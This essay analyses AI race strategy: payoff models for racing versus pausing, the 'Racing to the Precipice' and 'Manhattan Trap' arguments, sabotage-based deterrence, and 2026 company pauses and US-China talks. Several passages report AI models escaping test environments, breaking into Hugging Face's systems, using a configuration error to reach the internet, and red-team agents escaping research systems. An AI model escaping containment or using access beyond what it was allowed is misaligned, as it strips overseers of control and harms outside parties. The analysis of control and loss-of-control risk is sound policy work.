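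If copyable workers arrive, pay could collapse even in a well-chosen speciality, as it does in Hanson's market for uploads. People would then depend more on what they owned, or what their governments chose to give them, than on their skills. Savings would help in that case and in most others.

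## Racing ahead or waiting

A company or government that might lead in AI also has to decide whether to build as fast as possible or hold back and accept a greater chance that a rival takes the lead. The better choice depends heavily on how bad that would be, and therefore on whether the rival's lead would last.

### When racing pays

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer values its own win at 1, a rival's win at v, and a disaster that ruins everyone at 0. If it races, it has a 70 per cent chance of beating the rival, and whoever wins has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. If it waits, those chances are 30 and 95 per cent.

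Value of racing = 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3v)

Value of waiting = 0.95 × (0.3 + 0.7v)

| Value of a rival's win (v) | Racing | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

A rival's win does less harm if its lead fades, which raises v. Suppose life under a permanently dominant rival is worth 0.2 and a rival's temporary lead is worth 0.95. If the rival's lead has a 30 per cent chance of lasting, v is about 0.73 and the developer should wait. If the chance is 50 per cent, v is about 0.58 and the developer should race. The better choice switches from waiting to racing at about 40 per cent.

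The illustration assumes that waiting makes the outcome safer whoever wins, but a rival may not become more careful just because the developer does. Suppose the developer still has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding disaster if it waits and wins, but the rival has an 80 per cent chance if it wins, whether or not the developer waits. Waiting is then better only if v is above about 0.86. A developer that valued a rival's win at 0.8 should wait if the rival would slow down too, and race if it wouldn't.

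### A race in which teams choose their own risks

Developers can also choose how much risk to take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between several teams with these rules:

1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
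4. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. So 1 − e is the same as v, and people who expect the winner to dominate forever will usually have a higher e.

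Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, their enmity is 0.5, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety of 0.8, the follower could win by choosing just under 0.5. That would be worth almost 0.5 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. So the leader has to take more risk. If the leader chooses 0.6, the follower would have to go below 0.3 to win. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by competing. The leader stops at 0.6 and accepts a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

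The leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 would choose a safety of 0.3 and accept a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.5 or more could take every precaution and still win.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, all the teams choose the same safety, s. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But each of the n teams would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance when:

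s = µ / (e × n)

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ at 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5. The table uses the formulas in the paper to give the chance of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
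| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With µ at 10 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 0.75 per cent with two teams but only 0.04 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut corners under those conditions and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

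Armstrong and colleagues find that, surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks because it has little chance otherwise, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. They therefore suggest that teams might do better to keep their capabilities secret when enmity is high, though they acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

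The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows the value of µ for AI. The model also leaves out most ways to avoid a dangerous race, because each team chooses once and cannot respond to a warning incident, negotiate or change its mind. The model is more useful for showing how expectations can create danger. If two teams that know nothing about their capabilities come to believe that the winner will take everything, and their enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster rises from zero to a half, even if that belief is wrong.

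### The case for racing

The most common argument for racing is that somebody worse would otherwise win. In his second essay on slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026) quotes this line in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If an authoritarian government could make its lead permanent, v would be very low for people in democracies, and even quite large risks might be worth taking to prevent that.

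The other main argument is that a leader can use its lead to work on safety. If the follower is seven months behind, the leader can stop for three months to test its AI and still finish first, while a team that is level with its rivals would lose if it stopped. The Armstrong model supports this argument when every team knows how far along the others are, because a larger lead then lets the winner take more precautions.

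But the leader has to be willing to stop, and the lead has to be long enough for stopping to be worthwhile. Amodei writes, in an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. A leader might manage a few such delays, but if making superintelligence safe takes many years of work, as Lifland thinks, no lead of the present size would be long enough.

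Racing may also fail to create a lead, because rivals can speed up in response. Everyone then reaches the technology sooner, with the same gaps between them and less time for safety work.

A company that wants to set a good example doesn't need to be in front either. Amodei says Anthropic has persuaded rivals to adopt some of its safety practices by recruiting people who admired those practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company could do this from second place, as Amodei admits. A company far behind would have less influence, but thezvi's point still weakens the argument for being first.

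### The case for waiting

A developer that waits can learn from the leader's mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers could then check their own test environments for the same weaknesses. But this works only when the mistakes are survivable, so a developer could learn little from watching a rival lose control of a superintelligence.

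Waiting also makes entry cheaper. If training gets cheaper at the pace Tadepalli estimates for AI in general, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $160 million in two years. A late entrant might still profit from following a pioneer, as IBM did in computers. This is a good reason to wait only if the leader can't stop late entrants from winning a share of the market.

A developer that probably won't win has more reason to wait than one with a better chance. If, in the first illustration, racing gave it a 20 per cent chance of winning and waiting gave it 10 per cent, with the chances of avoiding disaster unchanged, racing would be better only if v were below about 0.3. So a distant follower should often stay out of a race that a close rival should join, though a follower that fears conquest may still think it has no choice but to race.

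The strongest argument for waiting is that it gives everyone time to prepare. The introduction to the Institute for Progress's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* mentions better security at biological laboratories and better alignment (getting AI to do what people intend). Governments could also use the time to negotiate. Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to agree on an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

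Lifland's plan depends on noticing in time that the negotiations have failed. If China were six months behind and used a long negotiation to catch up, the United States could lose its whole lead before it resumed development. The lead would shrink less if Chinese companies, which depend partly on imitating American models, slowed down too, and more if they kept improving at the same rate with their own chips and researchers.

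### Is racing self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence should reject the race. They say the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. If both assumptions are true, they argue, racing leads to three dangers.

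The leader's rivals might go to war to stop it. If a state believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it might attack American data centres or chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman mention a war game about AI races in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The leader could try to avoid an attack by keeping the project secret, but its construction and electricity use would be hard to hide. If rivals could steal the leader's research, they would have less reason to attack, but the leader would lose much of the advantage it was racing for.

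The leader might also lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is in general, but they argue that the military premise makes it both worse and more likely. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army would be disastrous. Such a system would also probably have had to improve very quickly to get so far ahead, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it.

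Even if the United States led the race and kept control of its AI, whoever directed a system that could overpower China could probably overpower Congress too. Racing to protect democracy might therefore destroy it, especially if the project had to be quick and secret.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Each state prefers mutual restraint, but would rather race than hold back alone. They illustrate it with payoffs like these, where each number is what a state gets from its own choice:

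| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

(The payoffs in the paper's own table seem to be in the reverse of the usual order, but the text fits this reading.)

If the chance that the rival holds back is p, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections needn't be perfect. Satellite images of data centres, whistleblowers, auditors and monitoring devices on chips might together give each side enough confidence that the other is holding back.

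The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would wait before waiting became the better choice. If it were worth 11, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who accepts that superintelligence brings lasting dominance, but thinks the three dangers are small, could easily choose 11. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons for a lower number, but they don't show that everyone who wants to race must accept it.

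Another of their examples shows how hard restraint can be without trust. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build its own, even though it knows that doing so might end the human race. An agreement that brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent would change its decision.

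Their argument about an unaware rival is also weaker than it looks. They write that if China didn't understand what superintelligence could do, the United States would have nothing to fear and so no reason to race. But a government might race to get as far ahead as it can before its rival understands, or simply to dominate. The paper deals only with states that seek security.

Verification has become harder since Katzke and Futerman wrote. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, though they acknowledged that this might change if developers could spread training over many sites or train with much less computing power. The companies closest to automating AI research in 2026 do that work with the same models and many of the same chips that serve their customers. Inspectors would need to see how Anthropic or OpenAI uses its own models, which is among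 the things those companies most want to hide. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control mostly fails because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal too many secrets.

Their argument is strongest against a government project that openly aims at military dominance. It applies less well to a company that improves its products every few months and may never announce that it is building superintelligence.

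### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from similar premises but think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They could secretly degrade its training runs, hack its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. Every state knows this, so none dares to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

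They argue that rivals have a reason to stop the leader even without knowing whether it would keep control of its AI. If it lost control, every state would be in danger, and if it kept control, its rivals would be at its mercy.

If the leader is seven months ahead and sabotage sets it back by eight, the follower is then a month ahead, and the old leader has the same reason to sabotage it. If both sides can keep doing this, neither can finish without the other's consent, so racing brings little benefit. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states keep the situation stable by making clear in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

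The paper's historical examples give little reason to expect states to carry out such threats. They include Russell's idea of a preventive war against the Soviet Union and American plans, considered in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither country, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. States may be more willing to attack a computer network, since that is much less drastic than bombing a nuclear site, but small attacks may do too little damage.

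Deciding when to attack would also be difficult. A plutonium reactor is a visible step towards a bomb, but a data centre that runs automated researchers looks much like one that answers customers' questions. If the decisive progress comes from better software on the same chips, satellites won't show it. A state might act too late if it waited for clear evidence, but by acting early it might start a war over an ordinary product. Sytsma's simulations also favoured acting early.

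The leader can also prepare for sabotage. It could spread its work over many sites so that no single attack would stop it, but each extra site gives spies another way in. Conversely, Katzke and Futerman point out that centralising a project for security makes it easier to destroy. Cyberattacks might become less effective as the leader's AI gets better at defending its networks, and the follower might then have to choose between bombing and giving in.

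Both papers expect rivals to consider attacking. Katzke and Futerman think an attack would probably lead to war, while Hendrycks and colleagues hope that fear of an attack will prevent the race. Hendrycks and colleagues could be right if each side knows what would provoke the other. So far, no government has publicly said what level of AI development it would attack to prevent, which makes a miscalculation more likely. Deterrence also discourages only bids for dominance, not the race to build ordinary AI.

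### How long developers paused in 2026

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that voluntary pauses by companies could not end the race. The leading companies did pause in 2026, but only briefly. The table compares the main pauses with a seven-month lead over Chinese models:

| Pause | Length | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, some training, summer | 2 weeks | 7% |
| OpenAI, most capable models, from September | 11 days | 5% |
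| Anthropic, start of next model's pretraining, from November | At least 6 weeks | 20% or more |

The actual loss of lead is probably smaller, because other research continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped only the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) meant to prepare models for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though outsiders cannot easily tell how large these were.

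OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI spent the time having teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between machines and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October. This is good evidence that even a short pause can be useful when a company knows what it wants to fix. But fixing a network in 11 days is much easier than working out how to control a superintelligence.

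In February, Anthropic made a pause less likely by dropping a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That fits the argument that a leader can use its lead to work on safety, but if American companies are usually within a few months of each other, Anthropic may rarely meet that condition.

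Anthropic nevertheless delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its trained parameters from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

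Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, since only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start. The company kept releasing products and listed its shares on 19 November, and the shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay became news. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, because its share prospectus had already mentioned a delay and false statements there carry legal risk. But it points out that Anthropic also decides when the work is good enough to start again.

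The objection about checking matters more than the one about motives, because a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know that the leader has slowed down, whatever the leader's reasons. Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly answered the objection about checking by inviting outside evaluators to work inside AI companies.

### Calls for a common slowdown

Companies mostly want to slow down together because each fears losing its place if it slows down alone. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down,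 because "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

In his September essay, Amodei went further and asked for "an extra year or two". By his later figures, that is at least as long as the usual American lead over China, and perhaps several times longer. The United States could therefore take that much time only if it was willing to fall behind or if Chinese developers slowed down too.

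Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. Competition with each other and with China, the prospect of huge share sales, and opposition from President Trump held them back.

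Amodei's November proposals are more specific. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to consider compulsory risk assessments and independent audits, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggests giving the government power to block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before passing each limit.

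Under the compulsory wait, each generation of models could not help build the next for at least two months, however fast automated researchers worked. Ord showed that this would rule out infinite growth at a finite date. Progress could still be very fast if each generation brought a large gain, but a follower would have more time to respond.

A waiting rule that applied only to American companies would also use up their lead. If it delayed each generation by two to three months and Chinese developers lost no time, a lead of 6 to 12 months would be gone after two to six generations. The rule would work far better if China adopted it too.

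David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would protect big companies from smaller competitors. He argued that large companies can spread the cost of audits over one family of models, while businesses that make many small custom models can't. Congress could avoid much of this problem by exempting small models, though AI safety advocates worry about some of those too. At the end of November, 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan reported no new laws.

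### The United States and China

Trump has resisted any rule that might slow American companies. He told Asian and Pacific leaders at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). "SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI in general.

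His government has still agreed to talk to China about the dangers. In September, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

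After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency's account, in which Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. None of these published commitments limits how quickly either country may develop AI or lets either inspect the other's data centres.

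Katzke and Futerman might reasonably see the dialogue as a first step toward trust. An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack, and shared testing methods would help if the countries ever agreed on limits. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced its tighter rules on renting chips abroad to Chinese companies. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, China threatened countermeasures if Washington went further.

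The chip rules give the United States a way to protect its lead without racing faster, and they could reduce what it would lose by pausing. They may also convince China that the United States wants to stay ahead permanently, which would give China more reason to race. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.
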